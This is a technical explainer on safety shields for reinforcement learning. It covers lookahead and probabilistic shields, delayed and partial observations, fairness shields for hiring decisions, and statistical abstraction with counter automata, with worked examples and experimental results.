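| Mode | Source of the risk | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Computed from known probabilities | Limit on risk holds from the first episode |
| Model-based | Computed from estimated probabilities | Holds with stated confidence after enough visits to every state and action |
| Model-free | Learned directly from experience | Holds only once learning has converged |

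The two learning modes look a fixed number of steps ahead and assume that the danger of an overly risky action will appear within those steps. This assumption is reasonable when a car has passed its last chance to brake or a submarine has little oxygen left, but not when danger builds up slowly.

"Enough visits" can mean a very large number. Errors in the probabilities accumulate over the steps, as they did on the route with 100 slippery tiles, so a longer lookahead needs more accurate estimates. The required number of visits to each state and action grows with (H/ε′)² times the number of states, where H is the lookahead and ε′ the tolerated error. With ten steps, an error of 0.001 and 100 states, this comes to ten billion visits, not counting a logarithmic factor and a constant. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer visits may be enough in practice, but the theorem wouldn't then guarantee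 safety.

The bound for the whole run also needs a correction. Goodall and Belardinelli require the step limits to add up to at most ε and the backup policy's risk at the start to be below ε, but these conditions don't keep the total risk below ε. Let ε be 0.1 and the limits for two steps 0.05 each. Suppose every first action has a crash probability of 0.09, after which the backup policy is safe. Because 0.09 exceeds the first limit, the shield uses the backup policy, which crashes with probability 0.09. On the second step, the agent proposes an action with a risk of 0.049, and the shield permits it. The total risk is 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.049 ≈ 0.135, which is above ε. The sum of the backup policy's starting risk and all the step limits is a valid bound. The Gaussian-process shield avoids the problem because its agent starts where the backup controller is safe.

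In experiments with known probabilities, Goodall and Belardinelli found that their shield earned more reward than the risk-budget shield on all four tasks, for instance 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid with bombs. They attribute this to the agent having a simpler choice, since it doesn't have to divide a budget among all possible next states. On the streaming task, their agent was safe in 95.1% of episodes, about one standard error below the required 96%. A version for *Seaquest* with screen images as input uses a neural network as its model of the game. It kept violations low and earned more reward than the methods it was compared against, but its safety depends on how accurate the network is.

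ProSh, the method that enforces a budget for expected cost without a model, also learns its backup policy. A neural network, the backup critic, estimates the lowest expected cost that the agent can achieve after each action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the expected cost exceeds the budget by at most

2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error in any state and γ is the discount factor for later costs. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.05 allows an excess cost of 10, which equals the entire budget in four of their six test tasks. Measuring Δ would require the true costs, and the method exists precisely for situations in which nobody knows them. Its safety therefore depends on an approximation error that the operator can't check directly.

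ProSh did better in the experiments than this bound suggests. In two running tasks, its average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and in two tasks that involved driving in circles, it did so after a few steps. In two harder tasks, which involved steering to a goal around hazards, the average cost also stayed within the budget, but in one of them the variation between the three training runs reached above it. All these figures concern averages, so a single run can exceed the budget even when the guarantee holds.

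### When observations arrive late

Even a shield with a perfect model can act on outdated readings. Suppose the water tank's sensor reports the level one second late, the valve has been open during that second, and the reading is 96 litres. The level may now be anywhere from 96 to 98 litres, and another second with the valve open could bring it to 100, so the shield must close the valve. With up-to-date readings, it could leave the valve open up to 97 litres. A one-second delay lowers that limit to 95 litres, and each further second of delay lowers it by another 2.

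*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) describes the general method. Let s be the last observed state, and a₁, …, a_δ the actions taken since then, where δ is the longest possible delay. The forward set contains every state that these actions could have led to from s. The next action must be safe in every state of this set, and the shield must also allow for delays in later observations.

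Some delays are too long for any shield to guarantee safety. In the tank, the range of possible levels grows by at least one litre with every second of delay, whatever the valve does. With a delay of 99 seconds, that range is wider than the safe range of 1 to 99 litres, so no sequence of valve settings is certain to keep the level safe.

When the shield replaces an action, it may have several safe substitutes to choose from. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* proposes two scores for comparing them. Controllability reflects how much delay the agent can cope with from a state, and robustness reflects how far the state is from danger. Because the current state is uncertain, the shield picks the substitute with the highest average score over the forward set, which contains the states the agent might be in. The average is only used to choose between safe actions, so it doesn't weaken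 the guarantee.

Cano Córdoba tested delay-resilient shields in a grid world and in the driving simulator CARLA. The grid-world experiments also measured how long the shields took to compute. In CARLA, the shields supervised the simulator's standard driver, modified to drive more recklessly. The simulated car moves continuously, but the safety game needs a finite model. The model therefore overestimates how fast the car accelerates and underestimates how well it brakes. If the car brakes better than the model predicts, the shield is more cautious than necessary and causes some unneeded braking.

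This approach works when the designer knows which direction of error is safe. Cano Córdoba instead validated the model of the car for a probabilistic shield in a simulated car park before comparing the shield with automatic emergency braking.

### When the shield never sees the full state

Under partial observability, some information about the state may never arrive. A robot in a dark maze may know only that it is on one of two tiles, one of which has a trap to the east. The shield has to track the set of all states that fit the observations so far and block any action that is unsafe in at least one of them, so it blocks the step east. If the robot then bumps into a wall that only one of the tiles has, the set shrinks to that tile, and the shield may permit more actions. Carr and colleagues' shields for partially observed tasks use this idea. The program must also know which observations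 are possible in each state. The main obstacle is the size of the safety game, which now runs on sets of states. A maze with 20 tiles has more than a million such sets, although many of them may never occur.

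## How is a shield built for a fixed number of steps?

Designers can keep a shield's computation manageable by limiting how many steps it considers. This number is the shield's horizon. A lookahead shield checks before every action whether harm could occur within the next k steps, so its horizon moves forward with the agent. In other applications, the horizon is a fixed end point. For example, a company that makes 100 hiring decisions may have to show a balanced record after the hundredth, so the shield must ensure that the record is balanced then, even if it was unbalanced earlier.

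### Looking k steps ahead

Write Rₖ(s) for the version of V_min(s) that counts only failures within the next k steps. With no steps left, R₀(s) is 1 if s is bad and 0 otherwise. A program then adds one step at a time:

Rₖ(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise the minimum, over all actions a, of Σ P(s, a)(s′) × Rₖ₋₁(s′).

The sum for a single action is that action's k-step risk. The shield permits an action if this risk is at most a limit λ. If no action qualifies, it permits only the safest one. A designer can replace λ with the δ-shield's comparison between each action and the safest one.

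On the lava board with the ledge, the agent can drop from tile A to tile B, from which the only way on is the tilted tile T. The risks depend on how far the shield looks:

| Steps ahead | Risk from T | Risk from B | Risk of dropping from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With a limit of 0.05, a shield that looks one or two steps ahead lets the agent drop over the ledge, but one that looks three steps ahead does not. If λ is 0, a lookahead shield is the same as a safety game stopped early. On this board, three steps are enough to give the same shield as the complete game.

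Limiting the shield to k steps also helps in random environments where an endless run is certain to fail eventually, because a shield without a limit would rate every action as equally unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting k to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure needs. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and k.

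The same article tests such shields on a drone that delivers a package among buildings while the wind pushes it off course with probability 0.05. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With λ at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone learned to fly between the buildings, slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and one with λ at 0, which took a longer route.

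### Computing risks while the agent is moving

A conventional shield needs the risk of every action in every state before the agent starts. For a game with four adversaries, Jansen and colleagues needed about six hours to compute these risks, even though they looked only ten steps ahead and handled one adversary at a time. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* describes how to compute the risks while the agent runs instead and only for states that it is about to reach.

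Many agents don't have to make a decision at every step, and the method relies on this. In the two-player game *Snake*, a snake can change course only at crossings. While the snake moves along a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP of everything that could happen until it reaches the next crossing and during the k steps after that. This MDP includes the opponent's possible moves and their probabilities. A program then computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision for each corridor leading away from the crossing. When the snake arrives, the shield already has the results and blocks the corridors that are too risky.

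If there is time, the shield repeats the computation whenever the opponent makes a choice. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to turn left or right, and the corridor on the right has a collision risk of 0.4 if it turns left and 0 if it turns right. The first computation gives a risk of 0.2. Once the opponent has turned, the shield can update this to 0.4 or 0.

The researchers timed 200 computations for each of several horizons. Up to a horizon of 17 steps, even the slowest computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average rose above ten seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon because each additional crossing within reach multiplies the number of positions the snakes could be in. The snakes' length made little difference, even though the number of possible positions on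 the whole board grows exponentially with their length.

The six hours and the one second are not directly comparable, because the six hours cover every state of a different game and the one second covers a single decision. An agent that plays for long enough may spend more time on online computation in total, but that time is spread over the run, and states that never occur need no computation. With a horizon of 15, a simple learning agent lost no training games to collisions.

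Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so the agent must have something safe to do, such as waiting, if the results are late. Online shielding therefore suits a factory robot whose tasks take minutes much better than a car in traffic.

Some lookahead shields don't need a written model. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues use the game's own emulator to try out what could happen over a limited number of steps. They wrote 42 safety rules for 31 Atari games and found that the best available agents broke most of them. Their shield made the agents safer overall. The approach needs an exact simulator that can run ahead of the real system, and few physical systems have one.

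### Danger beyond the lookahead

A lookahead shield can let the agent enter a state from which it can't avoid harm. Suppose a one-way corridor is 20 tiles long and ends at a cliff. A robot that enters can't stop or turn round, so it goes over the edge on its 21st step. A shield that looks 15 steps ahead finds no risk at the entrance and lets the robot in. The cliff comes within range on the sixth tile, and from then on every action has a risk of 1, so the shield can't prevent the fall whichever action it picks.

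Lowering λ would not help, because the 15-step risk at the entrance is exactly 0. The shield would need a horizon of at least 21 steps. Solving the full safety game reveals the danger however long the corridor is, but a designer who chooses a fixed k has to know how long after a mistake the harm can occur.

Brorholt and Galesloot measured how k affects their adaptive shield, with the limit on the k-step risk fixed at 5%. The table shows the results for the choice between two 100-step roads and for the gravity well.

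| Steps ahead | Roads: unsafe episodes | Roads: reward | Gravity well: unsafe episodes | Gravity well: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

On the roads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no better than no shield. It must have estimated the risk over those 75 steps to be within the 5% limit, so most of the danger was apparently towards the end of the road.

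Near the gravity well, each increase in k made the agent safer but reduced its reward, as expected, since a 5% limit over 200 steps is much stricter than a 5% limit over six. The choice of k is therefore part of the safety rule, and a designer who changes k should also reconsider λ.

A different remedy is to judge whole manoeuvres instead of single actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that speeds up towards a green light. This is safe at that moment, but the car may be unable to stop if the light turns red. The agent in the paper chooses among options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The safety of an option is the product of the safety probabilities of its steps, averaged over the ways the option could unfold.

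The shield learns this number from experience. After a step with safety probability p, it moves its estimate for the option towards p times its estimate for the rest of the option, or towards p alone if the option has ended. Suppose driving north takes five steps. The first four are harmless, and the fifth hits a pedestrian with probability 0.9. A shield that looks one step ahead does not intervene until the fifth step. Once the option shield has learned the risk, it gives the whole manoeuvre a safety probability of 0.1 before the car sets off and makes the agent much less likely to choose it.

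In tests on a simulated city map, an option shield that learned during training reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent with the same options, and by 83% compared with an agent trained under a safety constraint. A shield whose estimates came from earlier training left almost no violations. However, someone has to design the options, and each estimate covers only what happens until its option ends. If the car arrives safely at an intersection from which every road is dangerous, the option that took it there still counts as safe.

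### A rule that counts only at the end

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a rule with a fixed end point. A company in a bilingual country is building a customer service team, and the numbers of employees who speak each language may differ by at most 10% of the team's size. Candidates apply one after another, and an automated system recommends whether to accept each of them. The shield sees the candidate's language group, the recommendation and the cost of changing it, then makes the final decision without knowing who will apply next.

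The rule applies only after a fixed number of decisions, T. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) expresses this by giving the measured quantity a range of acceptable values at each step. The range includes every value until step T, when it narrows. The first hire always makes the team one-sided, so a limit applied from the start would be impossible to meet.

The shield can allow imbalances before step T, but it can't leave all the corrections until then. Suppose there are three candidates, each from group a or b, and both groups must have the same acceptance rate if both appear. The first two candidates are from group a, and the system recommends accepting the first and rejecting the second. If the shield allowed both decisions, group a would have an acceptance rate of one half. A third candidate from group b would then make that group's rate either 0 or 1, so the rates couldn't match. The shield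 therefore has to override one of the first two recommendations, even though the third candidate may be from group a.

### The cheapest shield that never fails

Such a shield has to satisfy two demands. The first is a hard constraint that takes absolute priority over the second, and it requires the rule to hold at step T on every trace that can occur with the shield in place, however unlikely.

The shield should also keep the cost of overrides low. Each override has a cost c, while agreeing with the recommendation has zero cost. The cost can reflect how confident the system is, so that reversing a borderline decision has a low cost and rejecting an excellent candidate has a high one. Cano and colleagues used the same cost for every override in their experiments, so the total cost depended only on the number of overrides. The best shield is the one with the lowest expected total cost among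 all those that meet the hard constraint.

To find it, let v(τ) be the lowest expected cost from trace τ onwards. At step T nothing more can be done, so

v(τ) = 0 if the rule holds, and ∞ if it does not.

Before step T, let x stand for the next candidate's group g, recommendation r and override cost c, and let θ(x) be the probability of this combination. Then

v(τ) = Σ θ(x) × min{ v(τ, x, agree), c + v(τ, x, override) }.

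For each possible candidate, the shield takes the smaller of the expected future cost if it accepts the candidate and c plus the expected future cost if it overrides it. The value of the trace is the average of these minima. This gives the lowest total cost because the cost of a run is the cost of the current decision plus the cost of all later ones, and the shield can choose the best continuation separately for each candidate.

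The infinite values enforce the hard constraint. A trace has an infinite value if both decisions about some possible next candidate lead to infinite values, however rare that candidate is. The traces with finite values play the same role as the winning region of a safety game, so the shield can always stay among them, whoever applies next. At step T, the only finite value is 0, which means the rule holds. If the empty trace has an infinite value, no shield can guarantee the rule.

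The probabilities θ(x) affect the shield's cost but not its guarantee. If the designer misjudges how often speakers of one language apply, the shield may override decisions at a higher cost than necessary, but the guarantee holds as long as the model gives a positive probability to every candidate who can appear. This requirement is much weaker than the one for a shield with a risk limit, whose guarantee can fail if a probability is wrong.

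### Two candidates, worked by hand

The smallest interesting case has two candidates. Each comes from group a or group b with equal probability. The system recommends acceptance with probability 0.8 for a candidate from a and 0.4 for one from b. If both groups appear, the two decisions must match. If only one group appears, the rule holds automatically because there is nothing to compare. Each override carries a penalty of 1.

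Without a shield, the rule can fail only if one candidate comes from each group, which happens with probability 0.5. In that case, the recommendations differ with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The system therefore breaks the rule in 0.5 × 0.56 = 28% of runs.

The recursion starts at the end. Suppose the first candidate was from a and the shield accepted them. A cost arises only if the second candidate is from b and the system recommends rejection, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The shield must then override the recommendation at a cost of 1, because following it would have an infinite cost. The value of this trace is therefore 0.3. The same calculation gives 0.2 after rejecting a candidate from a, 0.1 after accepting one from b, and 0.4 after rejecting one from b.

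With these values, the shield can weigh its options for the first candidate:

| First candidate and recommendation | Probability | Expected cost of agreeing | Expected cost of overriding |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, accept | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |
| a, reject | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 |
| b, accept | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 |
| b, reject | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |

Agreeing has the lower cost in every row, so the shield always waits for the second candidate. Its expected cost is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.28. This equals the failure rate without a shield, because the shield overrides exactly once, at a cost of 1, in each run that would otherwise fail.

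Overriding immediately is sometimes better than waiting. Suppose the first candidate is from b and the system recommends rejection, but the case is so close that an override has a cost of only 0.2. If such cases are rare enough, the values for the second step stay the same. Agreeing still has an expected cost of 0.4, since the next candidate may well be from a with a recommendation to accept. Overriding has a cost of 0.2 now and an expected cost of 0.1 later, or 0.3 in total. The shield therefore accepts the candidate, as it would for any override cost below 0.3.

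This early override departs from minimal interference. A shield that interferes only when it has no other choice would have accepted the first recommendation, and in 60% of cases it would never have needed an override. The lowest-cost shield makes 1.1 overrides on average instead of 0.4, but its total cost is lower because the first override has such a low cost.

If the lower cost of 0.2 applied to every recommended rejection in group b, for the first candidate as well as the second, the lowest expected cost of any shield would be 0.154, compared with 0.184 for a shield that always waited. Both shields would satisfy the rule on every run. Which is preferable depends on whether the costs capture what is bad about an override. A rejected candidate might argue that they don't, if the shield would have accepted that candidate at a different moment.

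### Why the calculation soon becomes impossible

The recursion assigns a value to every trace, and the number of traces grows exponentially with their length. In the two-candidate example, each step can continue in eight ways, because there are four combinations of group and recommendation and two possible decisions for each. There are 8² = 64 traces of length 2, about a billion of length 10, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ of length 100. Computing the values for a horizon of 20 decisions would take more than 36 years at a billion traces per second.

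The lookahead recursion has less of this problem because it runs over states and can ignore how the agent reached them. In the hiring problem, whether the rule holds at step T depends on earlier decisions, so the recursion treats the whole trace as the state.

In *Abstraction-Based Decision Making for Statistical Properties*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) study a more general problem, in which an agent has to maximise its expected reward over T decisions while meeting a hard constraint at the end. In one example, two clients bid for access to a server, which must earn as much as possible while giving both a similar number of turns. The recursion is the same, except that it takes a maximum over decisions and gives forbidden traces a value of minus infinity. On each of their three test problems, the plain recursion used up 200 GB of memory before the horizon reached ten decisions.

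This problem is PSPACE-hard, so a fast algorithm for the general case is unlikely to exist. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in this class. No such method is known, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Cano and colleagues explain that the hardness follows from a classical result by Papadimitriou, which already applies when the agent maximises its reward without any hard constraint.

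The result concerns the worst case, in which the next input, the reward or the rule can depend on every detail of the past. The problem is harder when a client's bids depend on how the server treated its earlier bids than when they follow a fixed distribution. The hiring rule is far from the worst case because it depends only on how many candidates from each group have applied and how many the company has accepted, so a program can merge traces with the same counts.

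## When can different histories be treated as the same?

Suppose a company must decide on 50 candidates, and the acceptance rates of groups a and b may differ by at most 0.2 at the end. After 48 candidates, 24 have come from each group, and the company has accepted 12 from a and 17 from b. About 8 × 10³⁹ different traces lead to these four numbers, because the candidates could have arrived in many orders and the system could have recommended either decision for each.

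Cano Córdoba uses this situation to show how a shield chooses between allowing a recommendation and overriding it. The system recommends accepting the next candidate, who is from b. If the shield allows this, the rates become 12/24 and 18/25, which differ by 0.22. It will then have to accept the last candidate if they are from a and reject them if they are from b. If the shield overrides the recommendation, the rates become 12/24 and 17/25, and the rule will hold whatever happens to the last candidate. With the probabilities from the earlier two-candidate example and a penalty of 1 for the last override, allowing the recommendation has an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The shield should therefore override now if the penalty for doing so is less than 0.3.

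This calculation uses only the four counts and the number of candidates still to come. The traces may differ in the penalty the shield has already accumulated for overrides, but no later decision can change that. A program can therefore work out the answer once and use it for all 8 × 10³⁹ traces. Cano and colleagues, who studied the general problem of maximising a reward under a hard constraint, call this statistical abstraction and prove a condition under which it is safe.

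### What a summary has to preserve

A statistic is any function μ that assigns a value to each trace. It is well-behaved if traces with equal values still have equal values after any common continuation:

if μ(u) = μ(v), then μ(uw) = μ(vw) for every w.

A sequence of coin tosses can be written with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The number of heads is well-behaved, because 110 and 011 both contain two heads, and their counts stay equal when the same tosses follow both.

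The mode, meaning the more frequent of the two outcomes, is not well-behaved. The sequences 110 and 111 both have mode 1. After two more tosses, both tails, they become 11000, with mode 0, and 11100, with mode 1. A program that merged 110 and 111 because their modes are equal would lose the information needed to compute the later modes.

The average fails too. The sequences 10 and 1010 both have an average of 1/2, but adding 11 gives 3/4 for one and 2/3 for the other. Recording the length as well fixes this, because the average times the length is the number of heads, and the average can be updated from those two numbers. Ferrère, Henzinger and Kragl (2019), in *Monitoring Event Frequencies*, likewise compute a running average from the sum and the sample size. The recursion for shields only merges traces of equal length, so the average alone would be enough there, but the mode would still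 fail, since 110 and 111 have the same length as well as the same mode.

The longest run of tails between two heads is not well-behaved, although Cano and colleagues list it as such. The histories 100 and 001, where 1 is heads and 0 is tails, each contain only one head, so the statistic is 0 for both. After one more head they become 1001 and 0011, and the statistic is 2 for the first but still 0 for the second. To fix this, the program must also record the length of the current run of tails and whether any heads have appeared yet.

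Besides being well-behaved, the statistic must determine the probabilities of the next input, the reward and the constraint without any other information from the trace. A list of the last five candidates and decisions is well-behaved, because two identical lists stay identical when the same new candidates and decisions are added. But the list is not enough for the hiring rule, which also depends on everyone who applied earlier.

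Reinforcement learning has a close counterpart for agents that see only part of their environment. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe an "information state", a running summary of the past that is enough to predict both the expected reward of each action and the summary's own next value. An agent that bases its actions on such a summary can do as well as one that remembers everything. Many learning programs instead use the last few observations, a method called frame stacking, which Sinha and Mahajan give as a simple example of a summary that can fail to meet these conditions.

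### Reading the statistic off a counter automaton

Finding a suitable statistic by inspection can be hard. Cano and colleagues therefore start from a counter automaton, which they adapted from the monitors of Ferrère and colleagues. It has finitely many states and counters, and the counters start at zero. For each new input and decision, it follows the one transition whose conditions on the counters hold. A transition can raise or lower a counter by one, reset it to zero or copy another counter's value into it. An output function computes a result from the current state and counter values.

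One example is a server that, at each step, grants access to either client A or client B. It should keep the longest wait short. The automaton has one state and three counters, for A's current wait, B's current wait and the longest wait so far. If the server's decisions are A, A, B, B, B, A, the counters change as follows.

| Access goes to | A's current wait | B's current wait | Longest wait so far |
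|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The statistic consists of the automaton's state and all its counters. It is always well-behaved, because the automaton's next configuration depends only on its current configuration and the new input and decision. The longest wait alone is not well-behaved. It is 2 after both A, A, B and A, B, B, but if B gets access once more, it stays at 2 in the first case and rises to 3 in the second.

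If the probabilities, the reward and the constraint each have their own automaton, the program runs all of them side by side and records all their counters. An automaton may record more than the problem requires. For example, the automaton for the server that must give both clients a similar number of turns counts each client's turns separately, but the signed difference between the two counts would be enough. The sign matters because giving A another turn increases the gap to 2 if A is ahead by one, but reduces it to 0 if B is ahead by one.

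Ferrère and colleagues call two sequences equivalent if every common continuation gives them the same value of the quantity of interest. Merging sequences that are not equivalent will give a wrong value after some continuation. In practice, a program need not merge all equivalent sequences, because extra counters increase the computation but don't make the result wrong. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) makes the general point that the full history already works as a state for such a recursion, and that a smaller state which also works need be neither unique nor minimal.

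### The recursion on merged traces

The recursion for full traces assigns a value to every trace, while the merged version assigns a value Vₜ(s) to every step t and value s of the statistic. Let s·(x, y) be the statistic's value after one more input x and decision y. To find it, the program can take any trace with value s, append x and y, and compute the statistic. Because the statistic is well-behaved, the result does not depend on which trace the program picked.

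At the horizon T,

V_T(s) = reward(s) if the constraint holds, and −∞ otherwise,

and before that,

Vₜ(s) = Σ θ(x | s) × max over y of Vₜ₊₁(s·(x, y)),

where θ(x | s) is the probability of the next input.

The earlier recursion for the minimum-cost shield merges traces in the same way. It adds the cost of each override when the override occurs, so it needs no counter for the total so far. The same method works for any reward or cost that is a sum of amounts from individual steps. A fixed distribution of inputs needs no counters either, and neither does a rule that forbids certain decisions outright, since the recursion can leave those decisions out. In the hiring problem, only the fairness rule needs counters.

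### Why merging leaves the best value unchanged

Cano and colleagues prove by backward induction from the horizon that Vₜ(s) equals the value of every full trace of length t whose statistic is s. Merging traces with the same statistic is therefore exact.

At step T, the reward and the constraint depend only on s, so all traces with the same s have the same value, which is the value the merged recursion assigns.

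Now assume that the claim holds for step t + 1, and take two traces u and v of length t with the same statistic s. If the same input and decision follow both, the extended traces also have the same statistic, because the statistic is well-behaved, and so by assumption they have the same value. For each input, the maximum over the agent's decisions is therefore the same after u as after v. The next input has the same probabilities after both traces, so the average of these maxima is also the same. This proves the claim for step t, and repeating the argument extends it back to the start.

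The best decisions carry over as well. At runtime, the shield only has to store the current value of the statistic and look up the decision in a table. It does not need a record of who applied or in which order.

Let N(t) be the number of different values the statistic can take on traces of length t. The program stores one number for each value, so its memory use is proportional to N(0) + N(1) + … + N(T). For each number, it goes through every possible input and decision, so its computing time is proportional to the same sum multiplied by the number of inputs and the number of decisions.

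For the number of heads, N(t) is only t + 1. Whenever N(t) grows at most polynomially in t, the time and memory do too, instead of growing exponentially. The PSPACE-hardness result still applies to problems that have no such small statistic.

### How many cases are left

A counter that rises by at most one per step has at most t + 1 possible values after t steps, so the number of joint values of r independent counters can grow like tʳ. Cano and colleagues print a formula that instead multiplies the number of states by t and by the number of counters, which gives too small a result. Two independent counters that each range from 0 to 99 have 10,000 joint values, not 200. This error doesn't affect the theorem, because the theorem uses the actual number of values, and tʳ is still polynomial in t when r is fixed.

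The hiring rule needs four counters, for the candidates who have appeared and the candidates the company has accepted, each counted separately for the two groups. They are not fully independent. Every candidate falls into one of four boxes (a accepted, a rejected, b accepted, b rejected), so the number of possible count vectors after t candidates is the number of ways to distribute t candidates over four boxes:

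N(t) = (t + 1)(t + 2)(t + 3) / 6.

With a single override cost, each step of a full trace has eight possible forms. The savings are enormous:

| Horizon | Full traces of that length | Count vectors of that length | Count vectors for all lengths up to the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 286 | 1,001 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,771 | 10,626 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 176,851 | 4,598,126 |

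For a horizon of 100, the printed formula would give 400 full-length count vectors. The correct number is 176,851, which is still easy to handle. With eight ways to continue from each count vector, the whole recursion takes about 35 million elementary operations. Cano and colleagues used it for their fairness shields and needed about one second and 30 MB of memory for 100 decisions.

Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of count vectors by about 15 but squares the number of full traces. Allowing more than one override cost adds inputs, which makes the computation slower but doesn't change the number of count vectors. With ten possible costs and a horizon of 100, there would be 80¹⁰⁰ full traces and still only 4,598,126 count vectors.

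### Three servers that must treat clients well

Cano and colleagues tested statistical abstraction on three versions of their server problem. The plain recursion had run out of its 200 GB of memory before reaching a horizon of ten decisions. With merging and a one-hour time limit, the program reached horizons above 400 in every version, and 60,000 for the server that balances its clients' turns. When the reward was a sum over steps, leaving out the reward's counter made the program even faster.

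The balanced server had to earn as much as possible over 1,000 decisions while ensuring that the two clients' numbers of turns differed by at most 5 at the end. The clients' average offers were almost equal, at 9.8 and 10.2. The table shows results from 100 simulated runs of this server and two others.

| Server | Average profit | Balanced at the end of every run? |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced on every run | 10,719 | Yes |
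| Greedy (always takes the higher offer) | 10,723 | No |
| Balanced on average | 8,267 | No |

Balancing the clients reduced the server's profit by only 4 units, or 0.04%, partly because the clients made such similar offers. When two offers are close, the server loses little by choosing the client who is behind, and it has 1,000 opportunities to do so. If one client were rich and the other poor, balancing them would reduce profit much more.

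The third server's low profit is puzzling. Cano and colleagues describe it as maximising expected profit subject to balance in expectation. Any policy that is balanced on every run is also balanced in expectation, so the best policy under the weaker requirement should earn at least 10,719, apart from small random differences between simulations. The third server was evidently not the best of its kind, so the comparison with the greedy server is more informative.

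In the second version, the server had to keep the longest wait as short as possible over 100 decisions. Here client B usually offered much more than client A, averaging 4.5 to A's 1.8. The server could give access to the lower bidder, but the total profit it gave up by doing so could not exceed a fixed budget.

| Budget for lost profit | Average longest wait, in steps | Profit compared with the greedy server |
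|---|---|---|
| none (greedy) | 24.4 | 100% |
| 5 | 12.35 | 98.75% |
| 15 | 7.94 | 96.25% |
| 25 | 5.55 | 93.81% |

The first 5 units of the budget cut the longest wait roughly in half. The next 10 units cut it by about 4.4 steps, and the 10 after that by about 2.4. The lost profit grew almost exactly in proportion to the budget, so the servers apparently used nearly all of it.

The third version has a single client, who becomes less likely to submit an offer after each rejection and more likely after each acceptance. The server may accept only a fixed number of offers in 500 steps. The probability of an offer depends on the number of acceptances minus the number of rejections, so one counter captures the client's reaction. Histories can therefore be merged even when the environment responds to the past, if its response depends on a small statistic.

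The best policy accepted offers above a price threshold. Servers with a larger quota started with a lower threshold because they could accept low offers early on to keep the client interested.

### Order is not always an obstacle

The longest wait depends on the order in which the clients get access, yet three counters are enough to track it. Cano and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they write that any property that depends on the order of events, such as a discounted sum, has an exponentially growing number of cases.

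A rule may also depend on the order of only the last few events. In the shields of Cano and colleagues for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, the program must store the last k positions in order. The time to compute such a shield is proportional to the number of actions multiplied by the number of possible positions raised to the power k + 1. With 100 possible positions and a limit on acceleration, for which k is 2, this is a million times the number of actions. The computation time does not depend on the length of the run, but each additional position the shield has to store multiplies it by 100.

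Discounted sums make histories harder to merge. Suppose each step adds an amount of 0 or 1, and each amount counts half as much as one a step earlier. Then (1, 0, 0) has the sum 1 and (0, 0, 1) has the sum 0.25. Every sequence of a given length has a different sum, because its amounts are the binary digits of the sum. A program that tracks the exact sum must therefore keep all 2ᵗ possible histories separate after t steps.

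This causes no problem for a reward, because the program can add each discounted amount when it arises. A hard limit on a discounted sum can cause a problem, depending on the discount factor. *Exact and Approximate Determinization of Discounted-Sum Automata* (Boker and Henzinger, 2014) studies automata that can process the same input in several ways and take the one with the lowest discounted sum. To find it, a program has to track how far each alternative is behind the best one. It can drop an alternative once the gap is too large for future amounts to close, since later amounts count for less and less.

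The same idea works for a hard limit. Let the limit on the sum above be 1.5, and let r be the remaining budget, measured in units of the next step. After an amount w, the new budget is 2 × (r − w). All future steps together add less than 2 in these units, so a run with a budget of 2 or more can never break the limit, while a run with a negative budget has already broken it. From 1.5, the budget becomes either 3, which is safe, or 1. From 1, it becomes either 2, which is also safe, or 0. From 0, it stays at 0 or turns negative. The program therefore has to track only the budgets 1.5, 1 and 0, plus one case for "safe" and one for "broken", however long the run lasts.

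If each amount instead counts two thirds as much as the one before, the discount factor is 1.5 and the new budget is 1.5 × (r − w). Two different sequences of equal length now never lead to the same budget. From a starting budget of 1.5, there are six unsettled cases after four steps, and their number keeps growing. This matches Boker and Henzinger's result that only finitely many gaps matter in their automata if the discount factor is a whole number, but for every other rational factor, some automaton has infinitely many that matter.

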